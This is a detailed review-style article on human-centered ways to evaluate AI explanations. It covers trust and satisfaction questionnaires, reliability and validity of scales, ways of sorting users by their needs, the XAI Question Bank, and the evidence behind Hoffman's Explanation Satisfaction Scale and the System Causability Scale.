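# Human-centered metrics for explanations: trust, satisfaction, mental models and task performance

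## What human-centered measures of explanations are for

Human-centered measures of explanations are questionnaires, tests and experiments that researchers use to find out whether an explanation of an AI system helps the person who receives it. An explanation here is information about how the system works or why it produced an output. Many early AI programs reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print those steps out. Most current systems are neural networks, whose outputs depend on a huge number of values adjusted during training, and printing those values would help almost nobody. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to produce more useful explanations.

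For years, developers of explanation methods largely relied on their own sense of what was understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called this standard "you'll know it when you see it." They thought it was reasonable up to a point, but it gave no way to compare two methods or to tell whether a method that worked in a hospital would also work in a bank. They also pointed out that many systems, such as machines that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation.

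They argue that explanations are needed when designers cannot write down everything they care about. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might be unsafe, or turn every idea of fairness in lending into a formula. An explanation gives a person the chance to spot what the specification missed. Whether they spot it depends on the person, so finding out requires a study with people.

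### Kinds of explanation

Stumpf, Teso and Daly give the example of a program that sorts tumors in medical images into five types, from type 1, the least dangerous, to type 5, the most dangerous. Types 2 and 3 are the pair that is hard to tell apart. The example appears in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science center Schloss Dagstuhl. If the program labels a new image type 3, what might the doctor see besides the label?

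One possible explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, this is usually a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. The doctor may be reassured if the map highlights the ragged edge of the tumor. If it highlights a ruler next to the tumor, the program has picked up an accidental pattern in its training images.

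The doctor might instead see a similar example, which is an earlier image that the program gave the same label, or a prototype, which is an image that represents type 3 in general. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the program would have labeled this tumor type 2 if its edge had been smoother. This is useful because doctors and programs confuse types 2 and 3.

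Finally, written rationales give reasons in ordinary sentences. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review, describes a study in which Ehsan and colleagues asked people playing the video game Frogger to explain their moves in words, and had other participants rate the explanations. The raters wanted rationales that were understandable, reliable and detailed enough, and they preferred ones with implications for what to do next.

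### Faithful to the model, useful to the person

Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. A researcher can test a saliency map's fidelity without a doctor by blanking out the highlighted pixels, running the model again and checking whether the label changes. If the label stays the same, those pixels probably mattered less than the map indicated.

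A test of usefulness has to involve the doctor, and it measures whether she classifies tumors more accurately with the map than without it, or catches more of the program's mistakes. An explanation can be faithful but not useful, or useful but not faithful. A full list of the network's internal values would be perfectly faithful and no use to her. A fluent rationale that mentions features the program never used could convince her completely, and her high opinion of it would then be part of the problem.

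Stumpf and colleagues argue that an explanation should be mathematically sound before anyone runs a user study on it. Not everyone at the seminar thought that explanations have to reflect how the model works, though. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI treats an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, however the model reached it. Two of his four criteria still concern users, namely whether they can understand the argument and whether it helps them predict the system's answers to other questions.

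Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. As a demanding baseline, they recommend measuring how much an explanation from another human would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part at lower cost. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, say what would have to change in an input to get a different output, or predict the model's output for a given input, whether or not that output is correct (forward simulation). Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses, which makes most sense once a study with human participants has shown that the proxy tracks what people can follow.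 *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, uses "functionally-grounded" more narrowly, for tests of whether an explanation reflects the model. It also notes that application-grounded evaluation is rare in that field because it takes a long time and fits only one application at a time.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open the problem of which stand-ins predict success in which real applications. Until someone solves it for a given application, a good score at the lowest level of evaluation is weak evidence of success at the highest level.

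### DARPA's program and the Hoffman model

The largest early push to test explanations on people came from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its 2016 call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the example of an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a data-analysis system that often raises false alarms. An explanation that made the analyst trust every recommendation more would fail to produce appropriate trust, because she needs to reject the false alarms and keep the rest.

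The program started in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems. Another team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and how to measure whether explanations succeed. Gunning and Aha hold that only experiments with users can show whether an explanation is effective, though they grant that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient.

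The model of explaining that organizes these experiments comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Before using the tumor program, the doctor is taught what it does and how to operate it. This gives her a first mental model, which is her own understanding of how the program works and when it fails. The explanations she sees while using the program then refine that mental model. For example, she may notice from the saliency maps that the program relies heavily on the tumor's edge, and conclude that its labels are unreliable when the image is blurred. A better mental model should improve her performance, and she should trust and rely on the program when warranted, overruling it on blurred images and accepting its label on sharp ones.

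Each step has its own measures.

| Step | What researchers measure | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The user receives an explanation | Explanation goodness, which independent researchers judge with a checklist; explanation satisfaction, which users rate after working with the system | Good, satisfying explanations produce better mental models |
| The user refines a mental model | Accuracy and completeness of the user's understanding, for example with a prediction task | People who understand the system better do better with it |
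| The user performs the task | Quality of the decisions that user and system reach together | Satisfying explanations raise performance |
| The user comes to trust and rely on the system | Answers to trust questionnaires; records of which advice the user followed | Better understanding leads to appropriate trust, and that to appropriate reliance |

Everything in the right-hand column is conjecture until someone tests it. Hoffman and colleagues introduce the chain with the words "by hypothesis", and *Measures for explainable AI*, a later version of the same work, concedes that the diagram is "deficient" as a psychological model. This caution is justified because people can feel satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is incomplete or wrong. Explanations with too much detail can reduce curiosity and leave a mistaken mental model in place. Good performance also does not require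 good understanding. In experiments by Berry and Broadbent that both versions cite, people could run a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly.

A researcher who measures only performance cannot assume that users understand the system. Hoffman and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with an expert's.

Gunning and Aha list four conditions in the program's experimental design: the new system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with only partial explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that offers none. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the first with the last addresses the more practical question of whether a buyer would be better off with the explainable system, since a team may have given up some accuracy to make its model explainable.

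### Constructs, items and reliability

Researchers cannot observe trust or satisfaction directly, so they infer them from users' answers or behavior, such as what users decide and whether they follow advice. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct, or a latent variable. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, warn against treating a construct as a real thing in itself, because it is only an indirect way of studying real phenomena.

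The usual instrument is a set of Likert items, which are statements such as "I can predict how the system will behave" that respondents rate on an ordered scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researcher then adds up or averages the answers. Using several items helps because a respondent may misread or quibble with any one of them, and these errors partly cancel out. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that scales with two or three answer options are less reliable than scales with five to seven, with little further gain beyond seven.

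Reliability is the consistency of an instrument. One way to check it is to give the same people the questionnaire twice. Cronbach's alpha is more popular because a single sitting is enough. *Reliability across content areas in progress tests assessing medical knowledge*, a study of Brazilian medical examinations, gives the formula:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (Σ sᵢ²) / s²_sum]

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i (how widely people differ on it), and s²_sum is the variance of the total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, so the second bracket and alpha are both zero. When people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others, the totals spread out further and alpha rises toward 1.

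If three items each have variance 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, the item variances add up to 3 and the variance of the total score is 6, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Adding four more items with the same variance and correlations raises alpha to about 0.88 without improving any item.

Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, report that textbooks and articles accept values from 0.70 to 0.95, and they cite a recommended maximum of 0.90. They also stress that alpha describes the scores of a particular sample, so researchers should calculate it each time. A value from computer science students does not carry over to nurses.

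### Why a high alpha does not establish validity

Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the construct its makers intended. A questionnaire must be consistent to be valid, but a consistent one can easily measure the wrong thing. For example, the items on a "trust" questionnaire might all measure how pleasant the program is to use. People would then agree or disagree with every item depending on whether they enjoy the program, so alpha would be high even though the questionnaire doesn't measure trust.

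A high alpha does not show that the items measure one construct, and *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* criticizes researchers who read it that way. Adding items can raise alpha even when a questionnaire measures several constructs. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats a calculation by Cortina for a questionnaire that covers three unrelated constructs, with items that correlate at only 0.30 within each. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen, which is close to the range that many researchers accept, although the three constructs are still unrelated.

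Repetitive items also inflate alpha. In *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, Alkhadim (2022) used a text-similarity program to estimate how much of the agreement between three similarly worded items came from their shared meaning. The items were about wanting to outdo other students, and 37 students had answered them. Removing the estimated overlap lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.79 in the worked calculation, though the abstract gives the lower value as 0.66. The method is new and the sample is tiny, so the exact size of the drop means little. Explanation questionnaires may have the same problem when they include one item on whether an explanation has enough detail and another on whether it seems complete.

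Factor analysis estimates how many constructs a questionnaire measures by looking for a small number of underlying factors that would account for the correlations among its items. Suppose a trust questionnaire has six items about confidence and four about wariness. If the confidence items rise and fall together while the wariness items vary separately, the analysis will find two factors, and a single total score would combine the two. Researchers normally explore the structure in one set of answers and then test it on another. Boateng and colleagues recommend ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 in all, which is more than many user studies recruit.

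Items that form a single factor may still measure the wrong construct, so validity needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. Construct validity is the extent to which scores relate to other measures as the theory of the construct says they should. A new trust questionnaire should agree with other measures of trust (convergent validity) and much less with measures of something else, such as how attractive people find the screen design (discriminant validity). Hoffman and colleagues use "construct validity" for something closer to what Boateng and colleagues call content validity, which is whether the items cover every facet of the construct. Two articles that both report construct validity may therefore have checked different things.

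Criterion validity is how well scores agree with an outside standard. When that standard is a later outcome, it is called predictive validity. If doctors who report high trust on Monday accept more of the program's labels during the week, the questionnaire has some predictive validity for reliance. That result would not show whether they accepted the right labels, which matters more for DARPA's purposes.

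### The lack of common measures

Researchers have had these tools for decades but apply them unevenly in XAI. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Stumpf complained that many XAI studies never involve people, and that the field lacks consistent human-centered measures for the studies that do. Timo Speith presented early results from a review of 160 publications, in which he counted nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating XAI systems. Many of these properties overlap, or are the same property under two names.

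Studies also use one name for several properties. Speith distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding an output and from understanding the model. A doctor may know that red on the map means "important" and see why the program classified this image as type 3, yet not know which images the program gets wrong. Two studies could therefore both report that explanations improved "understanding" after measuring entirely different things.

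Stumpf and colleagues also found that the seminar's starting taxonomy was mostly technical, with trust, reliance, satisfaction and the joint performance of people and AI either missing or poorly defined. They propose measuring both what users believe they understand and what they can show they understand. Comparing the two is useful because a doctor who overestimates her understanding of the program may rely on it too much, while one who underestimates it may ignore useful advice.

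## Matching the evaluation to the user and the question

Besides the doctor, the tumor program's developers may want to know why it mislabels blurred images, and a patient may want to know whether to agree to surgery. A prediction task could suit the developers, but it makes little sense for the patient, who has one tumor and no reason to guess how the program would label anyone else's. Researchers therefore have to decide whose needs the explanation serves before choosing a measure, and they have proposed several ways to group the people who might want one.

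### Sorting people by expertise or role

Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers and sorted users into three groups. AI novices use AI products in daily life but know little or nothing about machine learning. Data experts are data scientists and specialists in fields such as medicine who use machine learning for analysis or decisions but don't know the algorithms in detail. AI experts design the algorithms.

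Novices, data experts and AI experts have different goals, and researchers usually evaluate explanations differently for each group. Novices want to understand the system, judge how far to trust it, notice bias and find out which of their personal data it uses. Researchers mostly study them in controlled experiments, in a laboratory or online, and ask about understanding, satisfaction and trust. Data experts want to inspect, tune and compare models, and researchers usually run case studies in which a few of them try a tool on their own kind of problem. AI experts want to interpret and debug models, so computational tests of fidelity matter more. Task performance is relevant to all three groups.

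These pairings describe what researchers tend to do, which isn't always what they should do. Mohseni and colleagues found that studies of tools for data and machine-learning experts rarely made trust a core outcome and often looked at whether the experts kept using the tool. But a doctor counts as a data expert, and a doctor who relies too much on such a tool could miss a cancer. A researcher who followed the usual practice would not measure that risk. Mohseni and colleagues say they separate the groups mainly for convenience and that the goals overlap.

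Novices may also need information that the usual measures don't cover. *Better Together?* (2024), which concerns laypeople's deliberations about AI in public institutions, includes normative information among these needs, such as a justification for a design choice. Someone who fully understands how a welfare office's program scores her could still ask why the office uses it at all. She would get full marks on a comprehension test even if nobody had answered that question.

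In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) use the term "stakeholders' desiderata" for the interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands that people have regarding a system. If the aim of an explanation is to satisfy these, no single measure can be right for every study. Langer and colleagues also observe that it is often unclear how an explanation method is supposed to satisfy them. One remedy is to write down the expected steps before the study and measure each one. In a study of lending, the steps might be that the explanation shows a loan officer an error, the officer overrules the system, and fewer bad loans follow.

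### Separating what people know from what they need

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against sorting people by role or by expertise. A role such as "model consumer" covers both a doctor and her patient, who differ in medical knowledge and make different decisions. A scale from novice to expert ignores what people learn from living with an illness or doing a job for years. Both schemes also tie needs to types of people. They treat debugging as a task for developers, for example, although a nurse might be the first to notice that a program fails on certain patients. People's needs can change as they get used to a system, even if their role stays the same.

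Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (learned through long study), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (drawn from experience and values). People can have each kind in three contexts: machine learning, the field the data come from, and the wider social setting, or milieu. For example, when a program recommends whether a bank should grant a loan, the loan officer has formal and instrumental knowledge of lending. The applicant may have neither, but if she grew up in a neighborhood that banks refused to serve, she has personal knowledge of the milieu. Both would be classed as novices under a scheme that considers only machine-learning expertise.

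Needs come at three levels. The highest has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which Suresh and colleagues consider too broad for any method to achieve directly. Below these are seven objectives:

- debug or improve the model
- comply with standards or regulations
- decide how to act on the output
- justify an action that the output influenced
- understand how the system uses one's data
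- learn about the field
- contest a decision

The lowest level has five tasks: assessing whether one prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behavior, finding out what information the model uses, finding out how different factors influence the output, and learning the model's strengths and limits. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, if a prediction is found to be unreliable, the loan officer can overrule it and the applicant can contest it.

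Tasks are the best level for comparing similar explanation methods, because researchers can give everyone the same task and score the results. For a large system that people use in different ways, Suresh and colleagues suggest studying objectives through observation and conversation. Their account of knowledge also helps researchers choose substitutes for participants who are hard to recruit. Medical students may be acceptable substitutes for doctors because they share the doctors' formal knowledge. People who have never had trouble borrowing money are worse substitutes for loan applicants, because they lack experience that may affect how someone reads a refusal.

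Suresh and colleagues also coded 58 earlier papers with this scheme. Debugging and justifying decisions each appeared in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and understanding data use in six. The papers on the last two objectives mostly gave legal arguments for the need and offered few methods for meeting it. In some papers, the aim was to persuade the user. Suresh and colleagues left this aim out because the company deploying the system imposes it. Evaluators should still watch for it, since a persuasive explanation can score well on a trust questionnaire even if the system doesn't deserve trust.

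### The XAI Question Bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, represent users' needs as questions, because even a precise description of a person doesn't reveal what she wants to know at a given moment. To build their XAI Question Bank, they first listed existing explanation methods and identified the questions each could answer, taking several categories from earlier research on devices that respond to their surroundings. They then interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, whose products included decision aids for doctors and supply-chain managers. The practitioners listed questions users would ask about a product, then went through cards showing the draft categories.

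The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the draft categories covered 124 of them. Liao, Gruen and Miller discarded 22 of the others because they did not generalize across AI products. They put the remaining 24 in an extra group, which includes questions about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean. The nine main categories appear below, illustrated with questions about a refused loan. The explanations follow a guide in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), a sequel to the interview study.

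| Category | Example | Explanation that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | What does the program consider overall? | A ranking of features, or a set of simple rules |
| Why | Why did it recommend refusal here? | The features that mattered most in this case, or similar past cases |
| Why not | Why didn't it recommend approval? | Features that would have to differ, or typical approved cases |
| How to be that | What would have to change for approval? | A counterfactual |
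| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the refusal? | Ranges of values that guarantee the same output |
| What if | What if she borrowed less? | The output for the changed input |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Accuracy figures, uncertainty for each prediction, known limits |
| Data | Whose loans did it learn from? | A description of the training data |
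| Output | What should I do with this score? | A description of the output and its proper use |

The practitioners often ranked "why" questions at the top and said that users ask them after a surprising output. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance near the bottom, partly because they doubted that laypeople could do much with an accuracy figure. One practitioner worked on a sales tool that attributed a poor forecast for an item of clothing to its boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. This was a "what if" question, so making the tool's "why" explanation more faithful to the model would not have helped her.

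The bank is a limited guide to users' needs. Its questions come from practitioners at one company who spoke for users and mostly worked on high-stakes decision aids. The designers of the question-driven process needed new categories when they tried it on a crime-analysis system whose users configured their own models. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), which applies the bank to end users, found only a few papers that had used it to study user needs empirically.

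### From a question to a measure

In the four-step question-driven process, designers collect users' questions and the reasons behind them, sort both, choose explanations with the engineers, and test the design against what users said they needed. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* illustrates the process with a program that predicts patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalization. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to lower the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. The participants wanted to know which patients the program might get wrong, and none of the performance questions mentioned a standard accuracy metric. The team therefore decided to show the program's uncertainty next to each prediction.

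The team analyzed the reasons separately from the questions, because people asked the same question for different reasons. Some asked "why" to learn more about a patient, others to decide on the next step in her care, and others to check whether the prediction was reliable. A list of risk factors might answer all of them, but to find out whether it worked, a researcher would have to test the first group on what they learned about the patient, the second on their choice of care, and the third on whether they could pick out the bad predictions. The reason for asking is therefore a better guide to the measure than the question itself, though the question helps to choose the explanation.

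### Triggers and the curiosity checklist

In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues give a similar list of ten "triggers", questions that lead someone to seek an explanation. Four closely match questions in the bank: how the system works, what it just did, why it didn't do something else, and what it would have done if something had been different. Others concern operating the system, such as how much effort it will take and what to do when it gets something wrong. The triggers suit an operator better than someone affected by a decision. None is about the training data, and none is about how to get a different result, which is probably the first thing a refused applicant wants to know.

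Hoffman and colleagues pair each trigger with a goal. For "How does it work?", the goal is for the user to feel satisfied that they have understood the whole system. Taken literally, this would let a researcher stop at a satisfaction rating, even if the user's understanding was flawed.

The curiosity checklist turns some of the triggers into an instrument. Whenever participants ask for an explanation, the researcher asks why and lets them tick any of six reasons. They may want to know:

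- what the AI just did
- whether they understand the system correctly
- what it will do next
- why it did not make some other decision
- what it would have done if something had been different
- what they missed, because its actions surprised them

Existing curiosity questionnaires measure curiosity as a personality trait, with items on topics such as discovering new places. The curiosity checklist records curiosity about one system at one moment. The answers can show which parts of the system need explaining or that an explanation method is discouraging questions, and a system could use them to choose its next explanation. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest counting the ticks to measure the depth of a person's curiosity. That seems doubtful, because someone with a single urgent question would tick one box and score as barely curious. The checklist also misses anyone who never asks, including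 people who are confused but reluctant to admit it.

Designers can use the Question Bank before they build anything, but the checklist requires a working system or a convincing mock-up. Neither measures whether the person got a good answer.

### Which qualities matter in which context

Some researchers choose measures from a list of qualities that a good explanation should have. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* whether the important qualities depend on what the explanation is for. They collected 12 qualities from the literature, including completeness (the explanation covers everything the system uses), stability (it stays the same for similar cases) and translucence (it states its own limits).

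They then asked 35 XAI experts to rate how important each criterion was in up to six contexts, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Each expert imagined one of five applications, such as loan evaluation or medical diagnosis. A second group of 32 online workers with investment experience rated the criteria for an investment adviser in five of the contexts. The experts' ratings depended significantly on the context but not on the application, which suggests that what a bank's auditors need from an explanation might be closer to what a hospital's auditors need than to what the bank's loan officers need.

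These are the two groups' combined averages for five criteria in four of the contexts:

| Context | Faithful | Easy to understand | Complete | Conveys uncertainty | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing what the system can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.45 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| Making decisions with its help | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.34 | 4.31 | 3.88 |
| Learning about the field | 4.24 | 4.19 | 4.03 | 3.94 | 4.27 |
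| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 3.60 | 4.28 | 4.06 | 3.97 |

Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall, and novelty had the lowest. Auditors need faithfulness most, while people getting to know a system may give up some of it for an explanation they can follow quickly. The online workers cared more than the experts about personalization. For adjusting a system's settings, they rated it 4.09, while the experts rated it 2.94. The experts may have misjudged what laypeople want, or the two groups may have understood "personalization" differently.

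Liao, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights to score an explanation method for each context. Suppose a set of rules gets 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for ease of understanding, while a set of similar examples gets 0.3 and 0.9. With the auditing weights for these two criteria, the rules win by 5.29 to 4.52. With the decision-making weights, the examples win by 4.67 to 4.63, practically a tie. The weights differ too little to decide close cases. They also come from small groups of people imagining situations, and Liao, Zhang and colleagues warn that such opinions may not reflect how much each quality matters in actual use.

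Their objection to the common shortcut of using prediction tasks is more convincing, because someone could get every answer right in such a task without knowing which outputs are likely to be wrong. For decision-making, they propose testing whether people can tell from the explanation that a prediction is uncertain.

### One loan program, three users

The loan program can show how these choices fit together. Suppose it recommends refusing an application, and three people want an explanation.

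| | Applicant | Loan officer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What would I have to change to get the loan? | Should I follow this recommendation? | Is the model relying on something it shouldn't? |
| Explanation | A counterfactual: with $3,000 less card debt, the program would have recommended approval | The program's uncertainty about this applicant, and the factors that weighed most | A ranking of the features that matter across all applications |
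| Measure | She says which of several changes would reverse the recommendation, and the researcher checks by running the program | The share of correct recommendations she follows, and of incorrect ones she rejects | Whether she finds a fault that the researcher planted, and how quickly |
| Failure | She picks changes that would make no difference, or the only changes that would help are ones she can't make | She follows more recommendations of both kinds | She misses the fault, or "repairs" a part that worked |

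All three could answer the same satisfaction questionnaire and might rate the explanation four out of five while still failing in the ways listed in the bottom row.

To score the officer's test, the researcher has to know which recommendations were correct, but a bank only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them. The test cases therefore have to come from loans the bank granted, which leave out many of the riskier applicants about whom the officer most needs good advice.

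The applicant may also need to find errors in her file. If the bank recorded her income wrongly, the counterfactual would lead her to pay down her debt when she should contest the decision. To test for this, the researcher could put an error in a participant's file and see whether the explanation helps her find it. The officer may also need to justify the refusal to the applicant, in which case the researcher should test what the applicant understood after they talked.

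### Whether tailoring changes results

The case for tailoring explanations rests mostly on literature reviews, interviews and ratings of imagined situations. These are good evidence that people ask for different things, but much weaker evidence that people do better when they get what they asked for. Mohseni and colleagues cite one relevant study, in which Coppers and colleagues found that professional translators preferred a system with explanations when the explanations told them something they didn't already know. That supports fitting explanations to people's knowledge, but the study's finding is about preference, not the quality of the translations.

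Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, tested a tailored design. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews and learned that people look for cues such as personal detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. They then prompted a large language model to use these cues when explaining a classifier's verdicts in ordinary sentences. In an online study, 166 participants rated both these explanations and more technical ones that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier. They rated the ordinary sentences higher on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

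The comparison varied format as well as tailoring, because the tailored explanations were sentences and the others were highlighted words. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is not directly comparable. To isolate the effect of tailoring, they would have needed a third condition in which the same language model explained the verdicts without the cues from the interviews. The outcomes were also ratings, and a higher persuasiveness rating is desirable only when the classifier is right. Cues that readers already believe in may make an unfaithful explanation more convincing.

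A stronger test would test both explanations on both groups of users and measure each group on its own task. Half of the applicants and half of the loan officers would see the counterfactual, and the rest would see the program's uncertainty. If tailoring works, the applicants should do better with the counterfactual and the officers with the uncertainty. If one explanation is better for both groups, the bank can give it to everyone.

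## Rating explanations: goodness checklists and satisfaction scales

The simplest way to evaluate an explanation is to have someone rate it. Ratings are easy to collect, and the same questionnaire can serve almost any system. But the meaning of a rating depends on who gives it, when, and which statements they respond to.

### The Goodness Checklist and the Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues built two instruments for the first step in their model of explaining. Independent researchers or domain experts fill in the Explanation Goodness Checklist by answering yes or no to seven statements, without using the system. Users who have worked with the system fill in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, rating each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

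The 2018 version of the satisfaction scale has eight items. The 2023 version, in *Measures for explainable AI*, has seven.

| What the item covers | Goodness Checklist | Satisfaction Scale, 2018 | Satisfaction Scale, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the system works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being satisfying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enough detail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
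| How to use the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usefulness to the user's goals | No | Yes | Yes |
| How accurate the system is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | How trustworthy the system is | When to trust it and when not to | No |

The wording is also close. On the checklist, an explanation "is sufficiently complete", while on the satisfaction scale it "seems complete".

Ratings still depend on who gives them and when. Suppose a researcher looks through ten of the tumor program's saliency maps and ticks "yes" for detail. A doctor who uses the program for a month may find that the maps look much the same for types 2 and 3, the distinction she needs help with. She would then give a low rating for usefulness to her goals, the one scale item with no counterpart on the checklist. The researcher could also be more critical than the doctor. He may notice that the explanations don't cover blurred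 images, while a doctor who has only had sharp ones thinks nothing is missing.

The checklist's items come from the research literature on good explanations, which is the argument for its validity. Nobody seems to have established whether two independent judges would give the same answers, or whether explanations that get more yes answers satisfy users more. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that researchers' answers may be only crude approximations of an explanation's real quality. The phrase "helps me understand" is a particular problem because an XAI researcher already knows how to read a saliency map, and a user may not. The checklist is probably most useful for weeding out poor explanations before running a user study.

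The 2023 version of the satisfaction scale lacks the trust item, which makes it hard to compare with the 2018 version. Someone who rates the trust item 1 and everything else 5 averages 4.5 on the 2018 version and 5.0 on the 2023 version. The trust item was also the only one about telling good outputs from bad ones, which was the point of DARPA's program. *Measures for explainable AI* still lists trustworthiness among the attributes behind the scale.

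Researchers also make their own changes to the scales. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) found that only 19 of 73 papers shared an instrument with another paper in the sample. Of the four that used the satisfaction scale, one had eight items on a 5-point scale and another had five items on a 7-point scale.

### Evidence for the Satisfaction Scale

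Hoffman and colleagues began with nine items for measuring explanation satisfaction. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people judged whether each item was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. On an index from −1 to 1, agreement averaged 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among participants with doctorates. The second average is below the 0.50 minimum that Hoffman and colleagues cite, but they considered the agreement reasonably high. They also counted "useful but not essential" as support for an item, which made the test easier to pass.

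An item about irrelevant details was dropped because many participants found it confusing. It was the only item where agreement counted against the explanation. Without it, someone who ticks "agree strongly" for every item without reading gets a perfect score.

Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with so few people it was not statistically significant at the usual .05 level (p < .08). Eight items can add up to 40 at most, so an average of 42.75 is impossible. It would be possible with nine items, so the volunteers may have used the earlier draft.

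The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details, so the raters may have reacted to any of these. The raters were also judging explanations of familiar technology rather than of an AI system they had just used. Hoffman and colleagues call the result discriminant validity, by which they mean that the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. They did not compare the scale with measures of other constructs, and they report no factor analysis.

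They do report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, and later studies have calculated it for larger samples. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, gave a German translation of the eight items to 196 people and obtained 0.746. Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, obtained 0.91 with 1,252 people in Canada. If the items have equal variances, the average correlation between items was about 0.27 in the German study and 0.56 in the Canadian one. Because the German correlations are so much weaker, a factor analysis of that data might find more than one construct.

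Both studies also show that a satisfaction score reveals little by itself. Newen and colleagues compared accuracy percentages for image classifiers with a picture showing which images a classifier was uncertain about. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, even though most of the satisfaction items concern how a classifier works and a percentage contains no information about that.

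Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues predicted people's well-being from 20 questions about their lives. Some participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw one of five additions. On the 5-point scale, a chart of the most influential factors raised satisfaction by 0.92, and a version that let people change their answers and see how the prediction changed raised it by 0.91. Plain text raised it by 0.85 and a numerical breakdown by 0.78. A comparison with the general population, which did not explain the prediction, raised it by 0.22. Participants who saw only the prediction had to rate an explanation they never received, so part of each gain may come from the others having something to rate.

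### The System Causability Scale

In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) adapted the System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about software, into the System Causability Scale for explanations. "Causability" is their term for how well an explanation gives a user causal understanding in a particular context. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the researcher divides the sum by 50.

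As an illustration, one doctor rated the Framingham tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from factors such as age, smoking and cholesterol. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

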